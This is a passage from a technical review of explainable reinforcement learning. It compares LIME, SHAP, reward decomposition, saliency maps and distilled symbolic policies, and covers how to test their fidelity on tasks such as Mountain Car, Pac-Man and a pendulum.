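Luss and colleagues tested strategic states with two agents that played a small version of Pacman, one trained to eat food and the other to hunt the ghost. They asked participants which agent an explanation described. After removing likely duplicates, they had 32 responses, each covering ten explanations based on strategic states and ten based on VIPER, which distils a policy into a decision tree. Participants identified the correct agent more often with strategic states, a statistically significant difference. They called fewer than 5% of the strategic-state explanations unclear, against more than 25% of the VIPER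 ones. But the question was about an agent's overall aim, so the result doesn't establish that strategic states explain single actions well.

Calling these states goals is also an interpretation. Any policy that leaves a room has to use a door, whatever its goal. The method finds where the agent's paths converge, which may or may not be where the reward comes from.

### Comparing what two actions are expected to bring

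Reward decomposition deals with the reward directly. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, split the reward into a sum of types that mean something to a person, such as speed and safety. The agent learns a separate Q-value for each type, and these add up to the ordinary Q-value. (The Shapley values of the return in the previous section divide it among state features instead.) *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the difference between two actions as a list with one entry per type:

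Δ(*s*, *a*₁, *a*₂) = **Q**(*s*, *a*₁) − **Q**(*s*, *a*₂),

where **Q** is the list of Q-values by type. Suppose the delivery robot chooses between going right and going up:

| Type of reward | Right | Up | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Time | −4 | −2 | −2 |
| Collisions | −1 | −6 | +5 |
| Battery | −0.5 | −1 | +0.5 |
| Total | 3.5 | 0 | +3.5 |

With many types, such a list becomes long. Juozapaitis and colleagues therefore define a minimal sufficient explanation as the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages combined. Here the disadvantages total 2, so the 5 points for collisions are enough on their own. The explanation is that the robot takes the slower route because it predicts fewer collisions there.

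In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) used two user studies to compare reward decomposition with a summary of the agent's behaviour in decisive states. Reward decomposition was generally more useful for identifying an agent's priorities. The summary also helped when agents' preferences differed only slightly.

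Someone normally has to split the reward before training, so the method doesn't suit an agent that is already trained. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* extends it beyond DQN-style agents to actor-critic methods, which train a policy network alongside a value network, and uses it to find out why learning fails. If an agent wrongly expects collisions, its explanation of a bad detour will still be convincing.

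In Mountain Car, every step brings the same reward of −1, so there are no reward types to separate, but an explanation can still split the expected reward by time. *Explaining An Agent's Future Beliefs Through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* does this for DQN agents in Atari games, which need only some retraining and lose little performance. The split shows when the agent expects a reward and how another action would change that expectation. Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, similarly explain an action by the outcomes expected at each later step.

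### Choosing an explanation for a question

The right form of explanation depends on what the user asks and on what is available besides the policy. The first five questions in the table below concern only the policy, and a reader can often answer them by inspecting it if it is a short equation or tree. The last four also require a simulator, transition probabilities or reward estimates, whether the policy is symbolic or neural.

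| The user asks | Suitable explanation | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Would slightly more speed strengthen this choice? | LIME slopes for the margin between two actions | Queries and a stated neighbourhood |
| How much did each feature contribute, compared with a normal state? | Shapley values | Queries and a reference |
| What is the smallest change that would alter the action? | Minimal counterfactuals, or a generated frame for images | Discrete features and a distance, or a trained generator |
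| How much could change without altering the action? | Robustness region | Discrete features and a region small enough to search |
| Which facts are enough to guarantee the action? | Proved minimal reason | The network's weights, a verifier and a small network |
| What will the agent do next? | Simulated run, or a tree of later actions | A simulator |
| Where is it heading? | Strategic states | Transition probabilities or a simulator |
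| What does it gain by this action rather than that one? | Reward decomposition | Separate Q-values for each type of reward |
| When does it expect the benefit? | Expected reward or outcomes by time step | Estimates for each later step |

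## Testing a local explanation and using it to find faults

LIME and Shapley methods return numbers for any policy in any state, even when those numbers describe the policy poorly. Five checks can detect bad explanations without a human reader: fit, agreement on new states, stability, feature removal and recovery of a known policy. Each check can miss some faults, so a good score on only one is weak evidence that an explanation is accurate.

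### Fit and agreement

The usual starting point is how closely the surrogate *g* reproduces the policy's output *f* on the perturbed copies *z*ₖ of the state. With πₖ for the weight of each copy and *f̄* for the weighted mean output,

R² = 1 − Σₖ πₖ [*f*(*z*ₖ) − *g*(*z*ₖ)]² / Σₖ πₖ [*f*(*z*ₖ) − *f̄*]².

An R² near 1 shows that the surrogate describes the policy well in this neighbourhood, but not that the neighbourhood suits the question or that its states can occur. R² can also be low when the explanation identifies the right feature. For the Mountain Car rule "push right if the velocity is above zero" and a car at velocity 0.01, LIME correctly gives all the weight to velocity, yet R² for the action label is only 0.13 at a width of 0.005, 0.44 at 0.01 and 0.63 at 0.05. With normally distributed copies, it can't exceed 0.64 at any width.

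Repeating the calculation on fresh copies that were not used in the fit guards against overfitting. This matters most for flexible surrogates such as trees and evolved formulas. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) fitted linear explanations with five features to 5,000 copies, and the average error on fresh copies was always within 0.005 of the original error, even when the features were chosen from 1,652 inputs.

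For action labels, the natural measure is agreement:

agreement = fresh copies where surrogate and policy choose the same action / all fresh copies.

High agreement can be almost meaningless when one action dominates. At a width of 0.005, the velocity rule pushes right in 97.7% of copies. LIME's line, read as "push right" wherever it exceeds one half, agrees with the rule in 97.7% of copies only because it predicts "push right" for every copy. At a width of 0.01, the line agrees with the rule in 92% of all copies, but in only half of those where the rule pushes left. Reporting agreement separately for each action exposes this problem.

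### Stability

An explanation shouldn't depend on the random seed. To check, repeat the fit with new copies and compute, for each coefficient,

variation = standard deviation over runs / |mean over runs|.

For the velocity rule at a width of 0.01, the coefficient of 24.2 has a standard deviation of about 0.5 (2%) with 5,000 copies and about 3.5 (14%) with 100. Low variation shows only that there are enough copies. An explanation can be stable and still useless, as it is at a width of 0.002, where almost every run gives velocity a weight of zero.

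Small changes to the state are a separate test. Xiong, Hu and colleagues, in *XRL-Bench*, a benchmark from the game company NetEase, measure them with relative input stability (RIS):

RIS = max over nearby *s*′ of ‖(*e*(*s*) − *e*(*s*′)) / *e*(*s*)‖ / max(‖(*s* − *s*′) / *s*‖, ε).

Here *e*(*s*) is the list of feature weights in state *s*, the inner divisions are done separately for each feature, and ε is a small constant. A low score means that similar states get similar explanations. The formula works badly when a weight should be zero, as the weight on position should be for the velocity rule, because it then divides by zero or by a tiny value produced by sampling noise. It also penalises an explanation for changing where the policy itself changes abruptly, so the lowest score isn't necessarily the best.

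### Removing the important features

If an explanation ranks the features correctly, changing the top ones should affect the policy more than changing the bottom ones. Xiong and colleagues turn this into four measures and average each over all values of *k*:

- *AIM*: set the *k* highest-ranked features to a reference value, here zero, and count the share of states where the action stays the same. Lower is better.
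- *AUM*: do the same to the *k* lowest-ranked features. Higher is better.
- *PGI*: add a little random noise to the *k* highest-ranked features and average the change in output, |*f*(*s*) − *f*(*s*′)|. Higher is better.
- *PGU*: do the same to the *k* lowest-ranked features. Lower is better.

Good scores show that the ranking is somewhat related to what the policy does, but they don't measure whether the sizes of the weights are correct or, if the ranking uses absolute values, whether their signs are.

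Removal tests can also give a correct explanation a poor score. For the linear Mountain Car policy at position −0.5 and velocity 0.01, LIME recovered the slopes of the margin exactly, and velocity ranked first over the features' full ranges. The policy still pushes right if we set velocity to zero, but pushes left if we set position to zero. With *k* = 1, AIM therefore rates the reverse ranking as better. If we use the reference state from the Shapley calculation (position 0.1, velocity −0.02), replacing either feature changes the action. The test result depends on the reference value, as Shapley values do.

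Removing a feature to test its importance can also mislead when features duplicate information. If either of two features is enough to determine the action, removing only one leaves the action unchanged, so a feature the policy uses looks irrelevant.

### Recovering a known policy

The strictest check applies the explainer to a policy whose correct explanation is already known. With *w*ⱼ for the returned coefficient and *w*ⱼ* for the true one, the relative error is

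|*w*ⱼ − *w*ⱼ*| / |*w*ⱼ*|.

This can catch errors that the other checks miss. In the earlier example of ridge regression on unscaled features, the velocity coefficient was half its true value. R² would still be about 0.81, which many people would accept, and other seeds would give nearly the same result. But over the full ranges, position would wrongly rank above velocity.

If an explanation method passes a test on a linear policy, that is weak evidence that it will work on a network with thresholds and interactions. A more demanding test applies the method to a known tree or program with the same features and neighbourhood as the real case. The tester also has to check that the quantities being compared are of the same kind. By default, LIME sorts continuous features into bins, so its weights are not slopes and can't be compared directly with a linear policy's coefficients.

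### How LIME and SHAP have scored

An early comparison on trained agents favoured decision trees over LIME. *Interpreting Deep Learning-Based Networking Systems* (2019) presents Metis, a system that converts network-control agents into decision trees. For two agents, one choosing video quality and one managing data-centre traffic, the trees reduced wrong predictions by a factor of 1.2 to 1.7 and root-mean-square error by a factor of 1.2 to 3.2, compared with LIME and another local method, LEMNA. However, the experiment fitted LIME once per cluster of states rather than around each state. It therefore tested LIME as a rough approximation of the whole policy and can't show whether a tree explains a single action better.

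Xiong and colleagues ran seven methods on agents for four games with numerical state features. Three of the methods are variants of SHAP. DeepSHAP and GradientSHAP use the network's internal calculations to approximate Shapley values. TabularSHAP, which Xiong and colleagues devised, trains an ensemble of trees on logged states and actions and explains the trees instead of the network. The table gives the scores for two of the games.

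| Game | Method | AIM (low) | AUM (high) | PGI (high) | PGU (low) | RIS (low) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander | LIME | 0.323 | 0.472 | 6.179 | 3.755 | 2.871 |
| | TabularSHAP | 0.116 | 0.693 | 5.258 | 4.895 | 2.646 |
| | DeepSHAP | 0.188 | 0.663 | 5.988 | 4.321 | 2.623 |
| | GradientSHAP | 0.203 | 0.614 | 5.963 | 4.317 | 3.134 |
| CartPole | LIME | 0.613 | 0.564 | 0.646 | 0.329 | 34.063 |
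| | TabularSHAP | 0.134 | 0.960 | 0.452 | 0.522 | 30.734 |
| | DeepSHAP | 0.377 | 0.740 | 0.651 | 0.324 | 21.104 |
| | GradientSHAP | 0.268 | 0.827 | 0.655 | 0.312 | 18.520 |

Across the four games, TabularSHAP had the best score in seven of eight comparisons on AIM and AUM. LIME had the best score in four of eight on PGI and PGU, more than any other method. In CartPole, LIME did worse on AIM and AUM than a random ranking should, because removing the features it ranked highest changed the action less often than removing those it ranked lowest. Yet it came close to the best scores on PGI and PGU, which use small noise.

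The measures probably disagree because setting a feature to zero may be a large change, while the noise is small. PGI and PGU are therefore better for questions about small changes, and AIM and AUM are better for questions about what a feature contributed compared with a reference. Averaging all four would hide the disagreement.

LIME was less stable than all three SHAP variants in three of the four games. In a basketball game with 520 features, it also took around 10 seconds per explanation, compared with 0.003 seconds for TabularSHAP. These results are limited because every method ran with its default settings, and LIME's defaults are a poor choice for controllers. Xiong and colleagues also ranked features by both signed and absolute weight, and kept whichever ranking scored better.

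### Fidelity and relevance

"Faithful" can mean two things, and Koriche and colleagues show that they favour different explainers. They describe each case by yes-or-no features and put the model's output between −1 and 1. For a linear surrogate *g* around a case *s*,

fidelity error = average of ¼[*g*(*z*) − *f*(*z*)]² over nearby cases *z*,

relevance error = average of ¼[*f*(*z*) − *f*(*s*)]² over only those nearby cases where *g*(*z*) = *g*(*s*).

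When a model has two possible outputs, the relevance error is the probability that its output changes in a case that matches the original on everything the explanation mentions. In the earlier counterfactual example, the explanation "The delivery robot went right because it had a parcel" covers 12 states. The robot goes up instead in three of them, so the error is 25% if all 12 are equally likely. Adding the robot's column to the explanation reduces the error to zero. Requiring a low relevance error is weaker than requiring a proved reason, because it allows some exceptions.

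Koriche and colleagues explained 160 outputs of neural networks trained on 16 data sets, using five features per explanation. They compared LIME with surrogates that must match the network exactly at the case being explained, a condition they call anchoring. The anchored surrogate in the table comes from their optimisation solver.

| Data set | Fidelity error, LIME | Fidelity error, anchored | Relevance error, LIME | Relevance error, anchored |
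|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit approval | 0.108 | 0.107 | 0.043 | 0.007 |
| Postoperative patients | 0.130 | 0.140 | 0.142 | 0.069 |
| Speed dating | 0.182 | 0.208 | 0.257 | 0.196 |
| Bike sharing | 0.010 | 0.015 | 0.026 | 0.022 |

LIME had the lower fidelity error on 14 of the 16 data sets, but it had the higher relevance error on 15 and tied on the other. Its output at the explained case differed from the network's in all 160 tasks. In 7 of the 80 classification tasks, the difference was more than half the distance between the two classes.

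The mismatch between LIME's surrogate and the network at the case being explained can't directly cause LIME's relevance errors, although Koriche and colleagues attribute them to it. Adding a constant to the surrogate would remove the mismatch without changing which nearby cases get the same score, so the relevance error would stay the same. Requiring the surrogate to match the network at that case presumably helps by changing which five features the fit selects.

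None of these networks was a policy, but the definitions apply to policies with little change. To test an explanation of an action, one can hold the top-ranked features at their present values, vary the others within the neighbourhood and count how often the action changes. R² doesn't measure this, and the test is probably more important than R² for a reader who takes "because of these features" literally.

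### What a highlighted feature does not prove

All these checks concern the policy's outputs, but people often want to draw broader conclusions, such as what the agent has learned or what it is aiming at. For example, *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* presents saliency maps of game-playing networks as a way to see whether agents decide "for the right or wrong reasons".

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, examined how researchers had used saliency maps. In 11 papers, they found 46 saliency-based claims about agents. Forty of the claims offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour, and only three came with further experimental evidence. Some could hardly be tested, such as the claim that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

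They then tested three plausible readings themselves, in versions of two Atari games that let a researcher move objects or rewrite the score:

- In Breakout, the map lit up around a gap in the bricks, which suggested that the agent had learned to aim at such tunnels. When Atrey and colleagues moved the bricks sideways, the highlighting didn't move with the tunnel in the way this reading predicts. It depended heavily on where the tunnel was.
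- In Amidar, a maze game, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's own figure, as if the agent used it as a guide. The researchers froze the score, randomised it, reset it or made it count down. The agent did worse to differing degrees, but the saliency of the score barely changed.
- Also in Amidar, enemies seemed to become more salient as they came closer. Measurements over 1,000 frames showed no consistent relation, and moving the enemies had almost no effect on their saliency.

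The three failures are different. In the last one, the observers saw a pattern that wasn't there. The score did influence the agent, and the map correctly showed this, but it was useless for predicting how much harm a change would do. The Breakout result rules out a general response to tunnels, but an agent might still aim at tunnels in one part of the screen.

Part of the objection doesn't apply to LIME on state features. LIME changes the velocity, while a saliency method blurs or covers pixels, which may not correspond to any change in the game. LIME's coefficient therefore measures the effect of an intervention on the policy's input. But the altered state may still be impossible, and the explanation is just as tempting to over-interpret. Someone who learns that velocity decided the action may conclude that the policy understands the need for a run-up, even when the policy is just the velocity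 rule.

Weights from one state also cannot support a claim about behaviour over many steps. *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (2021) works through six typical questions about agents and finds that answering each one requires an experiment with deliberately chosen changes, because observation alone is not enough.

Atrey and colleagues still recommend using saliency maps for exploration. They suggest writing each hypothesis in a fixed form so that an experiment can contradict it: these objects are salient, so the agent has learned this representation, which produces this behaviour. I find this convincing for feature weights too, but it changes the standard of success. An explanation used this way may often be wrong, as long as it leads to real faults more often than a search without it would.

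### Mining rules and enforcing them

Tappler, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues (2025) hold explanations to roughly that standard in *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement*. Their method, LEGIBLE, uses LIME to help extract rules from a trained network, extends the rules to similar situations, and checks whether the agent does better when it has to follow them.

1. *Mine rules.* Run the agent for 600 episodes and log its states and actions. Apply LIME to a sample of the decisions and add up each feature's weights for and against each action. A standard rule-learning algorithm then builds rules from the log, preferring conditions that both separate the actions well and have high LIME weights. Some rules name an action to take and others an action to avoid. Only rules with at least 90% accuracy that apply in at least 1% of cases survive.
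2. *Generalise them.* A person supplies symmetries of the task. In Pac-Man, a rule about going north should still hold after a quarter turn, so it yields rules for east, south and west. In the driving tasks, a rule about one nearby car should hold for another, and a rule about changing to the left lane should have a mirror image for the right.
3. *Enforce them.* Run the agent again with one family of rules in force, overriding the network where they apply. If the average reward rises significantly, the network had learned something useful in one situation and failed to carry it over to its equivalents.

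One mined rule was, in effect, "don't go north if there is a wall and no food to the north". For the other directions, the network had learned only narrower rules with extra conditions, so it sometimes wasted moves on walls. Enforcing the same rule in those directions raised the reward.

Tappler and colleagues tested five DQN agents in each of six Pac-Man levels and five driving tasks. They compared LEGIBLE with random rules of similar length and with random changes to the agents' actions. The table gives the share of tests that revealed a weakness, then the average reward after combining the helpful rules.

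| Task | LEGIBLE | Random rules | Random actions | Original reward | With rules | After twice the training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man, small | 13% | 1% | 0% | 1,023.6 | 1,268.9 | 1,018.4 |
| Pac-Man, original size | 16% | 0% | 0% | 1,590.5 | 2,013.6 | 1,552.4 |
| Highway | 5% | 14% | 2% | 41.7 | 110.4 | 68.9 |
| Highway, fast version | 12% | 20% | 7% | 48.1 | 193.8 | 74.3 |
| Intersection | 12% | 0% | 6% | 11.5 | 12.7 | 11.7 |
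| Roundabout | 11% | 6% | 1% | 361.0 | 777.2 | 499.0 |

The evidence for LEGIBLE is strong in Pac-Man. It revealed weaknesses in 8% to 16% of tests, against at most 4% for random rules, and the combined rules raised the reward by 20% to 52%, while doubling the training time achieved almost nothing. The driving results are more mixed, because random rules revealed more weaknesses than LEGIBLE in three of the five tasks. The 5% rate on the highway is also no more than chance might produce at a significance threshold of 0.05. The paper reports a largest reward gain of 274%, but the averages in the table imply about 303%.

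It's hard to tell how much LIME contributes. Random rules lack both the symmetries and the conditions learned from the agent, and no baseline removes only the LIME weights. The experiments support the procedure as a whole, in which the decisive evidence comes from running the agent with the rules and measuring its reward.

An appendix to the preprint by Tappler and colleagues uses mined rules in the looser, exploratory way. Pac-Man can safely eat ghosts only while they are "scared", and agents trained with PPO kept running into ghosts that weren't. In the small level, features about ghosts appeared with similar frequency in the rules for PPO and DQN agents (ratios of 0.78 and 0.82), but features about whether a ghost was scared appeared far less often for PPO (0.21 against 0.60). A good hypothesis is that the PPO agents run into ghosts because they take too little account of whether the ghosts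 are scared. Switching the "scared" features on and off and watching whether the PPO agent changes course would test this directly.

### Faults in video streaming, heating and a game

*Cracking Open the Black Box* (Dethise, Canini and Kandula, 2019) applied LIME to Pensieve, an agent that chooses the quality of the next few seconds of a streamed video. Pensieve uses 25 state features to choose among six bit rates. Averaged over all decisions, three features carried 71.5% of the LIME weight: the previous bit rate (37.7%), the amount of video in the buffer (18.4%) and the latest network speed (15.4%).

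Dethise and colleagues then ran a removal test by replacing the other 22 features with their average values. The viewing quality stayed very close to the original. This supports the ranking and suggests that a simpler agent could be enough, though such averages could hide a feature that matters only in rare situations.

Their most striking discovery came from counting the agent's choices, not from LIME. The agent almost never used two of the six bit rates, 1,200 and 2,850 kilobits per second, even when the network speed suited them. It alternated between higher and lower rates instead, with little loss of quality. Weights for the actions an agent takes are a poor way to notice the actions it never takes, so it makes sense to look at basic statistics before explaining single decisions.

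LIME also gave network speed little weight when the speed was between about 1,000 and 1,600 kilobits per second. Dethise and colleagues wondered whether the agent treated such speeds as the default, but couldn't confirm it. A simpler possibility is that the agent's choice barely changes across that range. The local slope would then be small even if the agent used speed to distinguish that range from others.

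*Methodology for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Model for HVAC Energy Control* (Kotevska and colleagues, 2020) combined interpretability tools with systematic changes to the inputs of a heating-control agent, and evaluated the approach in a real house in Knoxville, Tennessee. Experts in the field discussed and confirmed the explanations. Their approval shows that the explanations were plausible, but experts can't see inside the network and might well approve a sensible explanation of a decision it made for some other reason. Later work on heating has moved towards readable controllers. *Go Beyond Black-box Policies* (An, Ding and Du, 2024) uses extracted decision trees to run the system, and *Rule extraction from deep reinforcement learning controller and comparative analysis* (Razzano, Brandi and colleagues) derives rules from a trained agent.

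Xiong and colleagues give the clearest case of an explanation helping to find a fault, in a bot for the fighting game *Naraka: Bladepoint*. Expert players follow one particular attack immediately with a special skill, but the bot kept repeating the attack before using the skill. The engineers first looked at a summary of what generally triggered the skill, which seemed normal. They then applied TabularSHAP to the single step where the bot should have used the skill but didn't. The main factor against using it was a state feature that marked the skill as unavailable.

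That feature was wrong because of a programming error. After an attack, the game failed to register that the bot was still on the ground, so it marked the skill as blocked. Once the engineers fixed the error, the bots learned the combination. The explanation of a single action revealed that the policy had been responding sensibly to false information, which a summary of its usual behaviour had not shown.

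## Obtaining symbolic and neural policies that can be compared

A local explainer works on an existing policy. Comparing a symbolic policy with a neural one requires producing both, and the method used can bias the comparison before any action is explained. Researchers can search directly for a readable symbolic policy that earns a high return, or they can use distillation, which means training a neural network first and then fitting a readable symbolic policy to it.

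### Direct search

Hein and colleagues found their Mountain Car equations by direct search. They had industrial plants in mind, where trying out bad policies costs too much, so their method learns from logged data:

1. Train neural networks on the log to predict the next state and the reward. Together they form a world model, which stands in for the real system.
2. Generate a population of random formulas.
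3. Run each formula in the world model from a fixed set of starting states and compute its return.
4. Build the next generation. Swapping parts between good formulas supplies 45% of it and new random formulas 30%. The rest are copies, simplified formulas and formulas with slightly altered constants.
5. After 1,000 generations, keep the best formula at each level of complexity.

Complexity is a weighted count of symbols. A variable, a constant or a plus sign counts 1, a division counts 2, and an "if" counts 5. The user gets a set of formulas, from very short to long, and can see how much return each extra symbol adds. On the same scale, the Mountain Car network used for comparison has a complexity of 1,581.

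Mikel Landajuela and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering Symbolic Policies with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use a neural network to generate the policy formulas one symbol at a time. They run each formula in the task and train the network to make the best ones more likely. They use the network only to search for formulas, so the finished policy doesn't contain it.

Trees are harder to train by gradient descent because a small change to a threshold leaves most actions unchanged. SYMPOL, the method in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024), applies the tree's tests as hard thresholds when it picks an action but treats them as smooth when it computes the gradient, so PPO can train the tree as it trains a network. The policy is an ordinary tree throughout, so it needs no later conversion that could reduce its accuracy. *Learning Tree-Based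 Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) argues that the approach extends to any gradient-based reinforcement learning algorithm.

Rule lists can also be evolved, as Shahnazari and colleagues do by running them in the task itself. The user can fix the number of rules in advance.

### Copying a neural expert

Behaviour cloning, the simplest form of distillation, records the expert's states and actions and fits a readable model to them. It often fails because the record covers only states that the expert visits. A car that always stays in the middle of its lane produces no data on how to get back from the edge. When the copy makes a small mistake and drifts towards the edge, it has no examples of how to recover, so it makes another mistake and drifts further.

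Suppose a cloned policy errs in 0.1% of the states the expert visits, and after its first error it acts wrongly for the rest of a 200-step episode. It takes about 19 wrong actions per episode on average, compared with 0.2 if its errors were independent. In the worst case, the loss from cloning grows with the square of the episode's length.

DAgger (dataset aggregation), which Stéphane Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Drew Bagnell introduced in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010), collects data where the copy actually goes:

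1. Run the expert, record its states and actions, and fit a first copy.
2. Run the current copy. In early rounds the expert may take some of the steps.
3. Ask the expert what it would have done in every state that this run visited.
4. Add these states and answers to all the earlier data.
5. Fit a new copy to the whole data set.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5, then keep the copy that does best in test episodes.

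*Inspiration Learning through Preferences* (2018) writes the policy that controls the agent in round *t* as

π*ₜ* = β*ₜ* π\* + (1 − β*ₜ*) π̂*ₜ*,

where π\* is the expert, π̂*ₜ* is the current copy and β*ₜ* is the expert's share of control. Step 5 then minimises the copy's total disagreement with π\* over all the collected states. A human expert would find step 3 tedious, but a network can label thousands of states in a moment.

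DAgger treats every disagreement as equally bad. VIPER, from *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018), adapts it to decision trees and concentrates on states where a mistake is expensive. Before fitting each tree, it resamples the data with the weight that *MAVIPER* (2022) gives as

weight(*s*) = V(*s*) − min*ₐ* Q(*s*, *a*),

the gap between the expert's expected return and that of the worst action. If two actions have Q-values of −20 and −20.1, the weight is 0.1. If they have −20 and −60, it is 40, so VIPER samples that state 400 times as often. For an expert without Q-values, such as a PPO network, VIPER uses the logarithms of the action probabilities instead.

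The weight has a weakness when there are more than two actions. With Q-values of −20, −20.1 and −60, the weight is 40, even though confusing the first two actions would do almost no harm.

According to *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023), VIPER's trees are much smaller than DAgger's but still don't offer the best trade-off between size and performance. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that VIPER's trees may also be too deep for a person to work through.

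### What a copy keeps and what it loses

Hein and colleagues compared the two routes. They evolved one set of formulas to maximize return in the world model and another to imitate a network trained in the same world model, then tested both on the real dynamics. In Mountain Car, the imitating formulas did almost as well as the directly evolved ones. In cart-pole balancing, the directly evolved formulas did better at almost every level of complexity, and their results varied much less between runs. The third task simulates an industrial plant, with three continuous actions, delayed effects and 180 inputs. The imitating formulas failed completely on this task, while directly evolved formulas with a complexity of 11 or more outperformed the network. The populations used for imitation were ten times as large, so a smaller search is unlikely to explain the failure.

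Imitation has the weakness already seen in MsPacman, where a surrogate that usually agreed with the network scored badly. Direct search avoids this problem by evaluating formulas on their return, but it needs a simulator or a good world model. Distillation can still succeed where the expert's behaviour is smooth.

In *SINDy-RL*, Zolman, Fasel and colleagues (2024) fit a cubic polynomial to a network's average action, using states from simulated runs of the network with a little noise added. In a task where a cart has to swing up a pole and balance it, the polynomial had at most 55 coefficients and the network had 4,674 parameters, yet their median returns differed by only about 1%. The polynomial is still hardly readable at a glance because it isn't sparse, even though the fitting procedure favoured sparse formulas.

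In the second example, an agent rotates a cylinder in a flowing fluid to reduce drag. The network cut drag by 8.7% and the polynomial by only 3.7%. The network had learned to switch abruptly between full rotation in one direction and the other. A cubic polynomial can't change that sharply, so it applied weak control in states where the network applied full force. The polynomial also reached states that the fitting data hardly covered, which is a common problem with cloning. More data might fix the second problem but not the first. A tree would probably suit this network better, because a tree's output changes in abrupt steps.

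Acero and Li (2024), in *Distilling Reinforcement Learning Policies for Interpretable Robot Locomotion*, copied networks that make a four-legged robot walk, trot, pace and bound. Ordinary DAgger gave them unstable gaits. They therefore let the expert take every step at first, then every second step, and so on down to every eighth. They fitted three kinds of copy:

| Copy | Form | Fit to the expert (R²) | Running alone |
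|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient boosting machine | Sum of small decision trees | 0.95–0.99 | Stable in all four gaits |
| Explainable boosting machine | Sum of curves and maps, each for one or two features | 0.96–0.99 | Stable in all four gaits |
| Equation | Up to 90 terms | 0.66–0.73 | Fails after a couple of gait cycles |

The boosted copies sometimes scored higher than the expert, by over 10% in one case. The equations did well only when the expert took some of the steps. When the expert took every second step, one equation scored 12% higher than the expert. Testing it only with the expert's help would therefore have made an unusable policy look excellent. Acero and Li add that a longer search might have found better equations.

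### What has to match

A comparison of explainability should hold five things equal: the task, the inputs, the return, the training budget and the type of output.

Tasks with the same name may differ. For example, the goal in Hein and colleagues' Mountain Car is at position 0.6 instead of Gymnasium's 0.5. A policy for an easier version of a task can be simpler, and someone who overlooked the difference would attribute that simplicity to the policy's symbolic form.

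Differences in inputs probably cause the largest bias. In video games, symbolic policies often receive named objects with coordinates, while the neural policies they are compared with receive raw pixels. A rule such as "if the ball is left of the paddle, go left" is then easy to read mainly because a separate object detector has already found the ball. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* notes that this detector is often a neural network. A fair comparison would use a neural policy that receives the same objects. If the detector will be part of the deployed system, its errors also need explaining, because the system then combines neural and symbolic parts.

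A policy that achieves less can also be simpler. For example, "always push right" is the most readable Mountain Car policy, but it never reaches the flag. In Hein and colleagues' cart-pole task, formulas with a complexity below 5 were clearly worse than the network in the world model, while those at 13 or above had a median penalty of at most 27.5, against 27.1 for the network. The longer formulas are therefore the ones to compare with the network. The network's size is also a choice. *Worrisome Properties of Neural Network Controllers and Their Symbolic Representations* (Cyranka, Church and Lessard, 2023) distils a large network into formulas and into a network with just 10 hidden units. Including a small network like this helps to separate the effect of being symbolic from the effect of being small.

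Training budgets are easy to miscount for distilled policies. Acero and Li's copies needed only 10 minutes of simulated walking per gait, but each expert had already needed 205 hours. Counting only the 10 minutes makes the readable policy look almost free. The opposite bias arises when researchers tune the network for weeks and run the symbolic search once with default settings. Thoma, Vassiliades and Michael (2026), in *Neural-Symbolic Integration with Evolvable Policies*, found in a classification task that learning readable rules took considerably more computation than training a network of similar accuracy. Luck matters too, so one policy of each kind is not enough. (Kohler and colleagues distilled about 40,000.)

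Finally, the two policies should produce the same type of output. A VIPER tree returns only an action, while the DQN it copies also returns Q-values, so an explainer can fit a smooth margin between Q-values for the network but only a yes-or-no label for the tree. Any difference between the two explanations may then come from the type of output rather than the policies. Zolman and colleagues' polynomial reproduces the network's average action but not its randomness, so comparing the two is misleading unless the network also uses its average action instead of sampling.

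Hein and colleagues' experiment meets most of these conditions. They trained their formulas and their network from the same log, using the same world model. Both kinds of policy controlled the same continuous actions and were evaluated with the same final test. In Mountain Car and cart-pole balancing, the network was also small, with 20 hidden units.

### Readable policies can still be unsafe

Engineers often want a readable policy because they expect it to be safer. Cyranka and colleagues tested this on a pendulum that has to swing up and stay upright. One of their test policies was a formula from Landajuela and colleagues:

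torque = −7.08 sin θ − (13.39 sin θ + 3.12 ω) / cos θ + 0.27,

where θ is the angle from upright and ω is the angular velocity. They evolved other formulas to imitate a large network. Imitation alone gave a mean return of −1,061, so they then tuned the constants for return, once by gradient descent and once by an evolutionary method.

Every policy was run in the simulator used for training and in one with a slightly different update rule. The training simulator updates the velocity first and uses the new velocity to update the angle, while the other computes both from the old values. The table gives mean returns over 100 episodes, and values closer to zero are better.

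| Policy | Training simulator | Other update rule |
|---|---|---|
| Landajuela and colleagues' formula | −150 | −703 |
| Distilled formula, tuned by gradient | −207 | −604 |
| Distilled formula, tuned by evolution | −165 | −659 |
| Network with 10 hidden units | −157 | −304 |
| Large network | −149 | −138 |

By the usual measure, the first formula is as good as the large network. Under the new, cruder update rule, its return collapses because from some starting states the pendulum keeps moving forever and never settles upright. Cyranka and colleagues call this behaviour persistent, and they proved by computer that these endless loops exist. The cruder rule does not fully explain the loops. For Landajuela and colleagues' formula, they also exist under both rules with time steps as short as 0.001 seconds, where the simulation is close to real physics. The gradient-tuned formula has one even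 in the simulator it was trained in.

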